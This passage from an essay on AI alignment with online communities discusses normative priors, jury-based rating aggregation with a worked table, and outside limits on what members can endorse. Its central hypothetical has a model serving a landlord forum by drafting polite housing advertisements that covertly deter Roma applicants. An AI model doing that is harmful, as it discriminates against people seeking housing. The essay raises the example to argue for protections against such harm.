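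Choosing the right text can have the same effect. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes game-playing agents that were rewarded both for completing a task and for choosing actions that a classifier labelled normal and decent. Frazier and others had earlier trained the classifier on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip in which one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well. In one game, a superhero could stop a bank robbery faster by beating an informant than by doing him a favour. Agents given both rewards behaved more considerately than those rewarded only for the task. The classifier's training text already marked which boy to copy, whereas an ordinary forum archive has no such marks.

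Imitating people's reasoning could be more useful than imitating their conduct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that imitating how people reason about right and wrong may be enough for most everyday situations, but not for questions far outside past experience, where developers would need a way to check a long chain of reasoning. How to treat a beginner is an everyday question, so a model that had learned from members' discussions of the forum's rules, including their objections to the mockery, might handle it quite well.

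### When members endorse harmful values

The formal helper has looked like the best of the three models because the community's members endorsed decent rules. Suppose a forum for landlords discusses at length how its assistant should behave. After hearing the relevant facts and the best objections, most members still want it to help them avoid renting to Roma families.

A model that imitated this forum would repeat its members' prejudices. A model that served their endorsed values could do more damage, because it would be good at getting them what they want. It might write polite housing advertisements that discourage Roma applicants without mentioning them, which would be harder to detect than abuse. Both models would count as aligned with the community, because one resembles it and the other serves it, but they would fail the people looking for a home.

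More deliberation wouldn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues mention that Pennsylvania denied black men the right to vote in 1838, after its constitutional convention approved the change by 77 to 45. The delegates presumably had plenty of time to hear arguments, but the people who stood to lose the vote had no say in the result.

It is clearer to say that a model can be aligned with a community even if nobody should build it than to make harmlessness part of the definition of alignment. Under that definition, "this isn't aligned with the community" could mean either that the model misrepresents the members or that the members are wrong, and they would deserve a different answer in each case. Al Nahian and colleagues describe a value-aligned system as one that pursues only harmless behaviour or goals that benefit people, which rules out any model that helps landlords discriminate. But they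 also describe following a particular group's norms as a subset of value alignment, and the two descriptions contradict each other when those norms are harmful.

Including outsiders in the decision is a better response, though not a complete one. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" of people whose ratings of a reply a model tries to satisfy. They suggest, for example, that an online community's moderation software could follow a jury that includes users who face extra harassment. If juror i gives a reply the rating uᵢ, one way to combine n ratings is

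w = [(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, w is the ordinary average of the ratings. As α grows, low ratings count for more, and in the limit only the unhappiest juror's rating matters. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, w is the geometric mean.

If a jury consists of three landlords who each rate a discriminatory reply 9 out of 10 and a fair one 6, the discriminatory reply wins at every value of α. Suppose a Roma tenant then joins the jury and rates the discriminatory reply 1 and the fair one 8.

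| Jury and method | Discriminatory reply | Fair reply |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords only, any α | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| With the tenant, α = 0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| With the tenant, α = 1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| With the tenant, only the lowest rating counts | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Giving more weight to the worst-off juror protects only people on the jury, and a simple average of the ratings still favours discrimination even if the tenant is included. Someone has to decide who sits on the jury and how to combine the ratings, and the landlords can't fairly make those decisions alone.

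Some protections should therefore not depend on ratings at all. In the previous section's design, the model chose its reply from A(x), the candidates that follow the members' rules. An outside limit adds a second filter:

A(x) = M(x) ∩ L(x)

Here M(x) contains the replies that the members' rules allow, and L(x) contains those that the outside limits allow. Members can change M but not L. Both an imitation model and a model that serves endorsed values need the L filter, because the imitation model's archive may contain replies that break the outside limits and members may endorse such replies.

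Sorensen and colleagues likewise want people to customise models only within certain bounds, but admit that choosing the bounds may be subjective or arbitrary, which reopens the question of neutrality. If the wider public's opinion sets the bounds, the result is imitation on a larger scale, and it could protect the wrong people. Talat and colleagues cite homophobia in the 20th-century United States as a view that was once broadly accepted. Bounds based on majority opinion at that time might have silenced a forum for gay people while allowing one that abused them.

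Defensible limits need not be neutral, but people outside the community, including those at risk, must be able to examine the reasons for them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum standard when they tested Delphi, and accepted that this standard excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. The autonomy principle gives a narrower reason for limits in the landlords' case, since a family looking for a flat hasn't agreed to let strangers obstruct its search.

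Narrow limits would also leave communities most of their freedom. A limit could bar a model from helping landlords discriminate and still let the landlords choose whether it is blunt, sarcastic or formal with them. Limits on harm that members want to do to themselves, as in a community that promotes eating disorders, would need a separate justification, because the harm may fall only on members. In either case, those who set the limits should publish them and hear challenges, since they can be as wrong about a community as its members can be about outsiders.
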